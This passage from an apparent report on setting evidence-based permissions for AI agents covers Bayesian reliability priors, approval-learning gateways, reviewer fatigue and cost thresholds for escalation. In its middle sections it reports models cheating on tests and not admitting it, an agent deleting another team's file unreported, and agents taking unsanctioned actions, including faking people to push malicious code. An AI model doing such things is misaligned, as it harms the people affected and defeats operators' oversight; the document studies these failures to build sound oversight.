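Suppose instead that the operator's only belief concerns the target itself. They are 90% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000, and they hope that testing will raise this to 95%. The least favourable prior now places 90% of its probability at exactly 1 in 1,000 and 10% just above it. Trials without failures can't distinguish between rates that are practically the same, so the guaranteed confidence stays at 90% however long the testing goes on.

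If the target, such as 1 in 2,000, is stricter than the belief, the guaranteed confidence is zero. This is because the operator's statement is compatible with a prior under which no agent meets that target, and testing can't give any probability to rates that the prior excluded.

To learn from clean trials, the operator therefore needs a justified belief that the failure rate is well below the target. If the operator starts with 90% confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000, showing that it is below 2 in 10,000 takes about 7,470 clean trials, nine times as many as for a target of 1 in 1,000. With the same prior, the conservative method requires more trials than the zero-failure formula for targets below about 1.33 in 10,000.

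### What a single failure does

A 90% prior belief that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000 allows all of that 90% to sit at a rate of zero. After one severe failure, this is the least favourable prior, because an agent with a rate of zero can't fail, so the failure rules out the entire 90%. Only the 10% above the target remains. The guaranteed confidence that the agent meets the target is then zero, and no number of later clean trials can raise it.

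The operator can still support the claim after a failure if it also assumes that no agent is perfect. With a minimum failure rate of 1 in a million, one failure raises the requirement from 830 trials to about 7,660. With a minimum of 1 in a billion, the operator needs about 6,900 trials more than that. With a uniform prior, the same failure raises the requirement much less, from 2,994 trials to about 4,740.

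For cars, Zhao, Salako and colleagues set the minimum fatality rate at one per 10^15 miles, because tyres and engines can fail even if the software is perfect. With 90% prior confidence, it takes about 186 million miles without a fatality to support the claim that a car has fewer than 4.12 fatal accidents per billion miles. If there is one fatality, it takes 3.88 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a uniform prior.

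*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, November 2025) defends this severity. A guarantee of zero means only that the stated beliefs can't rule out a very bad reading of the evidence, not that the software is bad. The paper solves the problem for any number of stated ranges of the failure rate. To keep a claim after a failure, the assessor must state probabilities for at least three ranges, for example "nearly perfect", "very reliable" and "everything else". The boundary of the second range must also be low enough for the claim, or no amount of success will be enough. In practice, the assessor needs evidence that the software is very reliable but not perfect.

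Salako and Muhammad also measure how much a uniform prior adds through its shape alone. With that prior, 4,602 clean demands justify 99% confidence that the software will handle the next 46 without failure. When they keep the uniform prior's probabilities for three ranges but allow any shape within each range, the requirement rises to between 39,294 and 46,861 clean demands, depending on where one boundary is set. The uniform prior's shape within the ranges, which few assessors would try to justify, therefore reduces the requirement by at least 34,000 clean demands.

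This question is about the next 46 demands, whereas the earlier ones were about an upper bound on the failure rate, and its least favourable prior is different. A prior that is cautious for one claim can therefore be optimistic for another, so an operator can't use one pessimistic prior for every claim.

### When a clean record lasts too long

All these figures rest on the assumption that trials are independent. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) examined what happens if the assessor slightly doubts this assumption. Their model adds a second unknown, the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. If this probability equals the overall failure rate, trials are independent. If it is 1, the results are perfectly correlated, so the software either passes every test in the series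 or fails every one. An agent with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would then have a 99.9% chance of a clean record, whether the series had ten tests or a million.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* extends the method to assessors with only a partial belief about the failure rate. Suppose the retailer is again 90% confident in a rate of at most 1 in 10,000, but also gives a 1% probability to positively correlated results. After n clean trials, the least confidence it can have in a rate below 1 in 1,000 is

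0.9 × 0.9999^n / (0.9 × 0.9999^n + 0.09 × 0.999^n + 0.01 × 0.999)

| Clean trials | Confidence if trials are certainly independent | Confidence with 1% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95.7% | 95.0% |
| 4,400 | 99.8% | 98.1% |
| 15,600 | Over 99.9% | 95.0% |
| 50,000 | Over 99.9% | 37.8% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.4% |

The doubt hardly matters at first. But an agent with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has only a 0.005% chance of completing 100,000 independent trials without a failure. Such a record would be far more likely if the trials were perfectly correlated, so the 1% doubt eventually outweighs the 90% belief. An even lower failure rate would also explain the record, but the operator never stated a belief in one. Salako and Zhao prove that any doubt of this kind, however small, eventually reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero. Doubt about negative correlation, where failures and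 successes tend to alternate, has no noticeable effect.

Long test series do occur in practice. A backup safety system at the Sizewell B nuclear power plant in Britain had a target of one failure in 10,000 demands. The classical method requires between 10,000 and 100,000 tests without a failure to give 99% confidence that the system meets that target.

The collapse shows that a long clean record, though not a bad sign in itself, can't rule out that the tests were too easy or that the checks missed failures. The retailer can investigate both possibilities directly by mixing in refund requests designed to mislead the agent and by giving the checking software some refunds known to be wrong. Either would be more useful than another 10,000 requests like those already tested.

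Confidence also persists if the system might be perfect. If the retailer were 90% sure that the agent never fails, confidence would rise towards 98.9% instead of falling. Such a belief may be reasonable for a simple reactor shutdown system, but hardly for a language model. A few failures can also help, because a series with both failures and successes can't be perfectly correlated. Later successes can then raise confidence towards certainty, though this may take a very long time.

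### Where a prior for an agent can come from

Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest basing prior confidence on history. The assessor finds what fraction of similar systems that passed the same checks later proved as safe as hoped, then lowers it a little as a precaution. In their example, the 90% could come from simple safety devices separate from the car's machine-learning software, such as one that brings the car to a stop. Engineers can verify these devices by conventional methods.

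The nearest equivalent for a refund agent is a hard gate outside the model, such as payment software that rejects any refund larger than the original order. An operator can inspect and test the few dozen lines of code involved and may have good grounds for 90% confidence in them, but has no comparable grounds for confidence in the model itself. For severe failures, the best-founded prior is therefore probably one about the barriers around the agent rather than its judgement.

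Tests before deployment provide evidence about the agent itself, but their results depend heavily on the set-up. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found that 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. Earlier audits had found cheating in 0.3% of one set of logs and in 3.4% of the successful runs in another. A prior based on either would have been too low by a factor of ten or more. The strictest warning against cheating reduced the rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more after a warning.

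An operator could also ask the agent about its own conduct. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried this after tests in which models had attempted to cheat. The models didn't consistently admit it, and they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. A prior based on such answers would be too favourable.

Expert judgement can fill some of the gaps. Conservative inference makes this easier by asking the expert for one or two probabilities instead of a full prior distribution. But going from 90% to 80% confidence doubles the testing required in the refund example, and few people can reliably tell those two levels apart. Salako and Muhammad list the best way to obtain such partial beliefs as an open question.

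Evidence from an earlier version of a system can reduce the testing a new version needs, depending on how confident the maker is that the new version is no worse. Zhao, Salako and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, enough to support the claim that it is as safe as a human driver. If its maker is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further testing. If the maker is 99% confident, the new version needs about 19 million miles of its own. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, far more than the first version did. This is because the maker had a strong belief about how safe the first version was, but believes only that the second is probably no worse than the first.

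### Borrowing a prior from other models

An operator with no record for its own agent might look up published failure rates for others. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports how often agents built on 20 models cheat during ordinary tasks. Each rate is an average over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

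The cheating rates range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Knowing the developer helps somewhat in predicting a model's rate, because the seven models with the lowest rates all come from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Faisal. But models from the same developer can differ widely. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, about an eighth as often as Gemini 3.8 Flash.

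Suppose a retailer bases its prior for an agent's cheating rate on GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% and gives that rate the weight of 1,000 runs, so the prior is Beta(8, 992). The agent it deploys cheats as often as Gemini 3.8 Flash. After 100 runs, 63 of them with cheating, the posterior mean is (8 + 63)/1,100, or 6.5%. If the retailer had given the borrowed rate the weight of only ten runs, the estimate would be 57%. A borrowed prior should therefore be weak enough for the agent's own record to outweigh it quickly.

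Similar failure rates among tested models can also be a poor guide to the rate of an untested one. In July 2026, The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reported results from AISI's cybersecurity tests, with 475 runs per model. Three OpenAI models cheated in 11.4% to 14.1% of runs, and Claude 4.7 Opus in 9.1%. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* quotes AISI's view that the training method, including alignment training, has a substantial effect on cheating, as does the model's capability. This is a good reason not to assume that a model with different training would also cheat in about a tenth of runs.

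Severe failures are harder still. AISI's *Incident Report* describes another cybersecurity test, in July 2026, in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

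The overall rate of 8.2% describes none of the models well:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

An operator who applied the 8.2% rate to Mythos 5 would have underestimated its rate by a factor of 2.5. The other five models had a rate of zero, but with a uniform prior and independent runs, 44 clean runs are compatible with a rate of up to 6.4%.

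These runs were also not independent. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. The nine bad runs out of 43 are so weaker evidence about Mythos 5's long-run rate than nine independent ones would be. The conditions were unusual too. AISI had switched off some safety filters and given the agents open internet access, and errors in some of the instructions led agents to believe that the task had no permitted solution. AISI warns that it can't yet say how likely such behaviour is in other settings. The 21% rate is a reason to take the risk of such behaviour seriously in a refund agent, but it is a poor estimate of how often it would happen.

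It is also unclear how minor cheating relates to severe failures. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that minor cheating is a warning of severe failures. That is plausible, but a cheating rate of 0.8% on ordinary tasks doesn't imply any particular rate of database deletions.

For common mistakes, an operator can at least detect a bad prior by using a range of priors instead of one, as Zhao, Robu and colleagues do. Suppose the retailer expects between 1% and 5% of refunds to be wrong and gives this belief the weight of 20 to 100 refunds. If 6 of the next 200 refunds are wrong, the range of posterior means narrows to between 2.3% and 3.7%. If 40 are wrong, it runs from 13.7% to 18.6%, wider than the retailer's original range despite the extra data. This widening is a sign that the prior and the record conflict. The method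 can't give a useful early warning about severe failures, because the record stays clean until the first disaster.

### Are priors arbitrary?

Two reasonable people can choose different priors and so reach different decisions from the same record. This is the usual objection to Bayesian permission rules, and the effect is largest for rare severe failures. After 1,000 clean trials, for example, an operator with 90% prior confidence could authorise the agent, while one with 80% could not.

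Trust scores have the same problem, because they also contain a starting assumption. In Microsoft's Rust package, 20 clean actions take a new agent from 500 points to 700, enough for write access and sensitive data. Suppose an operator wants 95% confidence that such an agent fails in less than 5% of its actions. By the conservative method, 20 clean actions multiply the odds of this by at most (1/0.95)^20, or 2.8. Even an operator whose prior belief was that the agent never fails must therefore have been at least 87% confident beforehand. For severe failures with a limit of 1 in 1,000, the prior confidence would have to be at least 94.9%, so the 20 actions add almost nothing to it. The decision depends on the starting score, and the scoring rule doesn't include the prior belief that would justify that score.

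If 700 points were never meant to imply 95% confidence, as a defender of scores could argue, an auditor has nothing to compare the threshold with. With a stated prior, the auditor can at least ask where the 90% came from, replace it with 80% and see whether the decision changes. The conservative method also shows which part of the conclusion follows from the stated belief, and it keeps the conclusion from depending on a curve shape chosen for convenience.

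However, an invented prior confidence of 90% is no better founded than an invented trust score of 500 points. By the zero-failure formula, checking the belief that an agent's rate of severe failures is at most 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean trials, more than most operators will ever have. Operators can test their judgement on minor mistakes instead. If a retailer records how confident it is that each new agent will get fewer than 2% of refund amounts wrong, a few hundred refunds per agent will show whether the retailer is right about nine times in ten when it is 90% confident.

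## A gateway that learns which actions its supervisor approves

An operator who estimates reliability separately for each kind of action has little evidence about any one kind. *Progressive Autonomy as Preference Learning* (Ou, 2026) proposes a permission gateway that counts evidence about one action partly towards similar ones. For example, if a supervisor has approved several changes to a project's source files, the gateway is more likely to allow changes to its test files. The gateway estimates how likely the supervisor is to approve a proposed action, whereas the Beta models of reliability estimate how often the agent fails.

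### A hidden tolerance behind each answer

Ou describes a proposed action by its tool, its inputs and the resource it would affect, together with its context, such as the task and the history of the session. Call all of this x. Ou assumes that the supervisor has a tolerance f(x) for each such combination, which can be any positive or negative number. Nobody observes this number. The gateway receives only a yes or a no, and the probability of a yes is

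P(approve x) = Φ(f(x))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. A tolerance of 0 gives a 50% chance of approval, 1 gives 84%, 2 gives 98% and −2 gives 2%. A supervisor with a tolerance of 1 refuses about one request in six, so a single answer is weak evidence about f(x).

The model also needs a prior for the tolerances of all possible actions at once. Ou uses a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. Under this prior, the tolerances for any set of actions have a joint normal distribution, and similar actions have strongly correlated tolerances.

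For one action on its own, this can give the same answer as a Beta model. If the prior for the tolerance has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, every approval probability is equally likely, which is the uniform prior. After ten approvals and no refusals, the predicted chance of another approval is then 11/12, or 92%.

### How evidence carries over

The difference appears with a second action that the supervisor has never judged. The table uses the same prior and shows the predicted chance that the supervisor will approve this action after approving the first one ten times.

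| Correlation between the two tolerances | Predicted approval of the second action |
|---|---|
| 1 (the same action) | 92% |
| 0.9 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 72% |
| 0 | 50% |

Refusals also carry over to similar actions. In Ou's example, after the supervisor refuses a DROP command, which deletes a database table, the gateway predicts that the supervisor is less likely to approve TRUNCATE, which empties one.

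Ou calculates similarity by multiplying three numbers, for the action, the context and the time between the two decisions. If these are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the similarity is 0.36. A low value for any one of them therefore makes an earlier answer nearly irrelevant. The time factor shrinks exponentially with the number of decisions since the earlier answer. An agent that is idle overnight therefore keeps its record, which it would not do under Microsoft's hourly deduction. As old answers lose weight, the prediction returns to the prior, which Ou sets so that the gateway asks its supervisor.

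Someone still has to define when two requests are similar, and requests that look alike can do very different things. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports about agents and files, gives the example of a routine-looking command that runs a setup script. Approving the command authorises whatever code the script contains, so the same command can have a new effect if the script has changed since the last approval.

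Anthropic found a related problem in its automated reviewer for Claude Code. In most of the missed dangerous actions the company examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented, sometimes because of an earlier approval of a similar action.

### Allow, ask or block

For each new action, the gateway calculates the mean μ and variance σ² of the tolerance. The predicted chance of approval is approximately

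Φ(μ / √(1 + σ²))

Uncertainty pulls this figure towards 50%. With a mean tolerance of 2, the prediction is 98% if the variance is zero but only 81% if it is 4.

The gateway allows the action if the prediction is above a high threshold, blocks it if the prediction is below a low one, and otherwise asks the supervisor. With thresholds of 90% and 10%, it would allow an eleventh request for the action in the table but ask the supervisor about one with a correlation of 0.9. Ou tunes the thresholds on simulated decisions while capping false allows, instead of deriving them from how bad each kind of error is.

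A prediction near 50% can mean that the gateway has little evidence, or that the supervisor approves such actions about half the time. The gateway asks the supervisor in both cases, but more answers improve the prediction only in the first.

### 1,500 simulated decisions

No public dataset follows one supervisor's decisions over a whole project, so Ou tested the gateway in a simulation. It has 18 tools, eight levels of sensitivity for the affected resource and seven kinds of task. The simulated supervisor's tolerance depends on factors such as whether an action is reversible and how far the damage could spread. The tolerance grows with experience, then drops abruptly at decision 750.

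Ou ran 1,500 decisions six times with different random seeds. Each run used the first 560 decisions for learning, the next 490 for validation and the last 450 for a test with fixed thresholds. The baseline learned about each tool separately.

| | Gateway, validation | Baseline, validation | Gateway, test | Baseline, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decided without asking | 68% | 100% | 64% | 93% |
| Accuracy of those decisions | 97.3% | 68.8% | 99.7% | 70.5% |
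| False allows | 2.4% | 2.7% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

A false allow is an allowed action the simulated supervisor would have refused. The false-allow rates of the gateway and the baseline on validation differ by only 0.3 percentage points, far less than the variation between runs, although Ou describes the gateway as safer. If these rates are shares of all automatic decisions, over 90% of the baseline's errors on validation were needless blocks. Sharing evidence therefore mostly prevented needless blocks. The accuracy comparison is also biased toward the gateway, because the gateway left the hardest third of the decisions to the supervisor, while the baseline decided everything itself.

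The best evidence for sharing comes from writing a file to a test directory, an action the gateway had never asked about. The gateway made the right decision 98.7% of the time, compared with 66.7% for the baseline. But Ou gave the gateway the same risk attributes that determine the simulated supervisor's tolerance. In a real project, an operator would have to guess which attributes matter.

The gateway needed 508 answers from the supervisor during validation and testing, while asking every time would have taken 940. The figure of 508 is hard to reconcile with the reported rates of asking, 32% and 36%, which imply only about 315 questions. Both rates are well above Ou's target of 10% to 15%.

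### Two weaknesses in the predictions

The gateway's probabilities are poorly calibrated. On validation, they differed from the simulated supervisor's true approval rates by 19 percentage points on average. They were too close to 50%, especially for actions unlike those the supervisor had already judged. An action with a true approval rate of 95% might get a prediction of 76%. These errors mostly lead to extra questions, and tuning the thresholds partly compensates. But an operator can't read a threshold of 90% as a 90% chance of approval, so the gateway loses some of the advantage of a probability over a trust score.

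Asking about uncertain actions had no advantage over asking at random, although Ou had also expected those questions to be the most informative. With the same number of questions, accuracy was 76.5% when they were about uncertain actions and 78.4% when they were chosen at random. In a second comparison, asking at random was ahead by 3.3 points when the supervisor's tolerance never dropped and by 0.4 points when it did. These gaps are small compared with the variation between runs, so they don't show that random questions are better.

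Ou explains that the gateway stops consulting the supervisor about a group of actions once it is confident about them, so it may not detect that the supervisor has later become stricter. One remedy would be to send the supervisor a small random share of the allowed actions. Ou instead suggests choosing questions by how much information they are expected to provide, and giving old evidence less weight.

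### What people approve

In the simulation, the supervisor's answers are correct by definition. Real supervisors often approve requests without looking closely, and the gateway would count these approvals as tolerance of the actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in Anthropic's earlier report. A gate that allowed everything would agree with these users 97% of the time, about as often as Ou's gateway agreed with its simulated supervisor on validation.

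Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work on programming tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, to measure how often people catch a dangerous request. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

A model that predicted these testers perfectly would give the dangerous command an 86% chance of approval overall, and about 95% late in a session. With a threshold of 90%, the gateway would run the command without asking late in a session. Ou's time factor makes this worse because it gives the most weight to the supervisor's latest answers, when they may be most tired.

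The retailer would have the same problem. If 10% of its agent's refunds are wrong and employees catch 13.6% of those, they will approve 98.6% of all refunds. The gateway would learn that refunds are nearly always acceptable.

Anthropic published the experiment to support its own automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less about the damage. But even if developers were three times as careful with their own code, they would still approve most dangerous commands.

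*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use programming agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was still 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. It was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents, compared with 43% among those who didn't. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to check the agents' requests less, so approvals may be least informative where agents do the most on their own.

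Approvals are probably better evidence for some actions than for others. In the same survey, 36% said they often approved internet or external tool access without close review, but only 21% said this about requests to read passwords and other sensitive files. Of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they check more carefully when an agent asks to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Both surveys rely on self-reports, though, and Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command most of the time.

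### Fewer prompts and more approvals

An experiment with 113 people without software backgrounds gives some reason to doubt that Ou's gateway would improve its supervisor's attention by asking less often. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had them supervise a simulated agent that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group was asked to approve each action individually. Another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money and deleting things.

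The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but fewer prompts did not lead to stricter decisions. The group with rules blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the unrequested actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions themselves. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, people had approved 133. Some participants may have been happy with these actions, and the two groups' tasks differed in more than the number of prompts.

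### Predicting real people's choices

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, trained a similar kind of model on real people's answers. They asked 205 participants which personal data an AI assistant could share with tools such as a travel-booking service. When the requested data was unnecessary for the task, participants shared it about 78% of the time if they wrongly thought it was necessary, and about 38% of the time if they recognised that it wasn't.

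The model combined a participant's earlier choices with those of people who had made similar choices. It was 85.1% accurate at predicting whether the participant would always or never share an item. Predicting "always" every time would have been 69% accurate. Accuracy rose to 94.4% when the model decided only the 25.9% of requests it was most confident about.

People's choices are therefore partly predictable, especially with a few examples. The model's accuracy was 66.9% with no history for the participant and 77.7% with answers from one to four earlier tasks. But it was much less accurate for some sensitive items, such as payment details (59.1%). Most of its errors there were refusals to share data that the participant would have shared, which is the safer mistake.

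All these figures measure agreement with the participant. If someone habitually shares unnecessary data, a perfect prediction of their choices will share it too.

### Other labels for the same method

The gateway should predict approval when the decision depends only on the supervisor's preference, such as whether an agent may reorganise their files or email colleagues at the weekend. Even then, each supervisor probably needs a separate model. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave agents, while differences between activities such as testing and planning accounted for only 2.1%.

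To judge safety, an operator needs evidence that doesn't depend on a human reviewer's attention. OpenAI used both this kind of evidence and users' approvals when it tested an automated reviewer for Codex. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) checked how often the automated reviewer would obstruct users, and found that it approved 99.1% of the requests users had approved. They measured safety separately, on constructed cases where the agent went dangerously beyond its instructions, and the automated reviewer blocked 90.3% of those.

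The retailer could keep Ou's mathematics but label refunds using later checks instead of the employee's clicks. Φ(f(x)) would then be the probability that a refund is correct, and evidence about full refunds would still count partly towards the estimate for partial refunds. These checks take more work than clicks, so the retailer would have fewer labels. It could also add a few refunds that it knows are wrong to the approval queue, to test how reliable the employee's approvals are.

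## Setting the threshold from the cost of errors

Ou's gateway allows an action when the probability that its supervisor would approve it is above a threshold, which Ou tuned on simulated decisions. An operator can instead calculate the threshold from the cost of a failure and the cost of asking a person.

### The expected-loss rule

Suppose an action fails with probability q, a failure costs L, and asking a person costs c. If the person catches every failure, asking always costs c, while acting alone costs q × L on average. The agent should therefore act alone when

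q × L < c, or q < c/L

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that no other threshold minimises the expected cost if the estimates of q are accurate. If the estimates are consistently too high or too low, the cost rises with the size of the error.

If an interruption costs the retailer $2 and a severe failure costs $10,000, the threshold is 1 in 5,000. With a uniform prior, the mean failure rate after n clean trials is 1/(n + 2), so it takes 4,999 clean trials to get below the threshold. Smaller losses require much less evidence:

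| Loss if the action fails | Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean trials until the mean is below it | Clean trials until the 95% bound is below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | 5% | 19 | 58 |
| $400 | 0.5% | 199 | 597 |
| $4,000 | 0.05% | 1,999 | 5,989 |
| $10,000 | 0.02% | 4,999 | 14,977 |

An agent with ten clean refunds has a mean failure rate of 1/12, so it may issue refunds of less than $24 alone, if a wrong refund costs the retailer the amount paid. The operator can also reduce the number of clean trials required by making failures cheaper. If a backup cuts the cost of a deleted database from $10,000 to $100, the threshold rises to 2%, which takes 49 clean trials to meet.

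An agent won't necessarily apply this rule by itself. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told eight language models how accurate their predictions were likely to be, then let them act or hand the decision to a person. One model handed over half its decisions at an accuracy of 53%, while two would have handed over most of them even at 100%. The arithmetic is easy to teach, but estimating the failure rate is harder. After training on worked examples, a small model made almost every decision correctly when given the accuracy figure. When the researchers withheld the figure, the model made up its own and was right only about 84% of the time.

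### When the person misses the mistake

If reviewers catch only a share d of failures, a review prevents an average loss of d × q × L, and the agent should act alone when this is less than c. The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. If reviewers catch failures at that rate, the threshold for a $10,000 loss rises from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 680. Careless review makes asking less worthwhile but doesn't make the action safer, so the operator may do better to improve the review or block the action.

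*Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) gives an example in which GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, checked 100 plans for rearranging blocks. GPT-4 caught only seven of the 45 invalid plans, accepting the other 38, and rejected one of the 55 valid ones.

The harm done by asking also varies. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) adds an extra penalty for questions that are demanding or poorly justified. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands after many prompts, so each unnecessary question probably makes later reviews less effective.

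Under the simple rule, an operator should review either every action of a given kind or none. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a term for errors that build on other unreviewed errors, and reviewing only some of the actions can then have the lowest total cost. In its example of a low-stakes agent, the expected harm per action is about a third of the cost of a review, and the total cost is lowest when the operator reviews about a fifth of actions.

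### Thresholds for allowing, asking and blocking

A gate that can also block needs two thresholds, and costs can determine both. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) gives an example from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. When an automated software test fails, either the latest change broke something or the test is unreliable. Ignoring a real fault takes up two hours of developers' time, removing a harmless change takes one hour, and asking a person takes 15 minutes.

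If b is the probability of a real fault, ignoring the failure costs 2b hours on average and removing the change costs 1 − b hours. Ignoring it is therefore cheapest when b is below 0.125, and removing the change is cheapest when b is above 0.75. Between these values, a person should decide. An estimate of 0.3 that should have been 0.5 does no harm, because both lead to the same decision.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, compared ways of choosing which actions to check in simulated tasks of 20 actions each. Each method used the same amount of computing and could verify an action, try it in a sandbox or send it to a person.

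| How the gate chose actions to check | Tasks with a seriously harmful failure | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of failure | 14.8% | 6.9% |
| Size of the loss | 4.4% | 13.8% |
| Probability × loss | 5.8% | 12.6% |
| Probability × loss, plus the cost of each check | 7.0% | 8.7% |

Total harm was lowest when the gate used the probability of failure times the potential loss. Checking the actions with the largest potential losses prevented more of the serious failures. Both rules did much better than using probability alone. But the simulation assumes that requiring a person's approval prevents 96% of failures. With reviewers like Anthropic's testers, the rules that rely most on human approval would lose much of their advantage.

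### When uncertainty should also count

The expected-loss rule uses only the posterior mean, which is enough if every failure does the same harm. The rule therefore lets an agent with no failures in 4,999 trials act alone, even though the probability that its failure rate is below 1 in 5,000 is only 63%.

The mean failure rate isn't enough when a series of losses could ruin the operator. Suppose one agent is known to fail once in 5,000 refunds. Another has a 99% chance of never failing and a 1% chance of failing once in 50. Both have a mean failure rate of 1 in 5,000, so each has an expected loss of $10,000 over 5,000 refunds. But the second agent has a 1% chance of failing about 100 times and losing $1 million, unless someone notices the first few failures and stops it. A 95% credible bound wouldn't reflect this risk, because the agent has a 99% chance of never failing. The retailer would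 need a stricter bound, or would have to count bankruptcy as worse than the dollars lost.

Uncertainty also matters if a law, contract or company policy limits the failure rate itself. An operator that must be 95% sure the rate is below 1 in 5,000 needs 14,977 trials without a failure, even if far fewer would bring the expected loss below the cost of asking.

Finally, the operator can learn something about later actions from a review. Suppose the retailer thinks there is an 80% chance that an agent gets 1% of its $40 refunds wrong and a 20% chance that it gets 20% wrong. The mean error rate is 4.8%, just below the 5% threshold, so the rule lets the agent act alone. Over 1,000 refunds, its errors would cost $1,920 on average, while reviewing every refund would cost $2,000.

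The retailer could instead review the first 50 refunds and keep reviewing only if at least four are wrong. If reviewers catch every mistake, this costs about $790 on average. The 50 reviews cost $100 and nearly always reveal which kind of agent it is, which is worth far more. Samani and Atkeson recommend continuing to check some of a model's outputs even when its error rate is low, since a decline would otherwise go unnoticed.

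### BaRe-Mem's break-even trust

Feng, Huang and Poria (2026), in *BaRe-Mem*, derive a threshold for a related decision, whether a language model should consult other models before it answers a question. Bad advice can talk a model out of a correct answer. Let κ be the model's accuracy alone, ρ its accuracy with trustworthy advice, and δ the accuracy it loses with bad advice. If T is the estimated probability that the best available advice is right, the accuracy with consultation is

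T × ρ + (1 − T) × (κ − δ)

Setting this equal to κ gives the break-even trust:

T* = δ/(ρ + δ − κ)

For example, suppose a model is right 70% of the time alone and 90% of the time with good advice, and bad advice lowers its accuracy by 20 points. It should consult when T is at least 0.2/0.4, or 50%. If it is right 80% of the time alone and the other figures stay the same, the threshold rises to 67%. The formula applies when good advice helps and bad advice hurts. If even good advice makes the model worse, it should never consult.

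BaRe-Mem estimates all four quantities from earlier questions whose correct answers are now known. It uses the same formula as Ou's gateway to turn a mean and a variance into a probability. Feng and colleagues tested it on nine benchmarks while replacing a growing share of the advice with confident wrong answers. The table shows the results for one model, Qwen3-14B, on the harder benchmarks.

| Misleading advice | Accuracy alone | Accuracy if it always consults | Accuracy with BaRe-Mem | Questions on which BaRe-Mem consults |
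|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.5% | 69.8% | 76.1% | 90% |
| 50% | 66.5% | 60.4% | 71.6% | 76% |
| 100% | 66.5% | 50.6% | 68.6% | 21% |

BaRe-Mem also gives more weight to reliable advisers, which accounts for some of the improvement. But a version that weighted the advice and always consulted did worse, eventually, than the model alone, so the option not to consult also helped. Around 170 questions with known answers were enough for a clear benefit.

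The break-even trust is a threshold for consultation, not for permissions. It assumes that every wrong answer is equally bad and that consultation itself causes no loss. A permission gate would have to account for a person's time and the loss from each kind of failure, so it would need the expected-loss rule.

### A budget for wrong actions

An operator who can't estimate the cost of a failure may still be able to limit how many failures to accept. *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) starts from such a limit, called a budget. Three language models debate a multiple-choice question for up to four rounds. After each round, the system either acts on the current answer or continues the debate. If it hasn't acted after the last round, it defers to a person. The budget β is the largest acceptable probability that the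 system acts on a wrong answer.

To decide, the system finds earlier questions on which the models had a similar level of confidence in their leading answer and a similar margin over the runner-up. It then calculates a lower bound on the probability that the current answer is right:

share of k similar answers that were right − allowance for imperfect similarity − √(ln 400/(2k))

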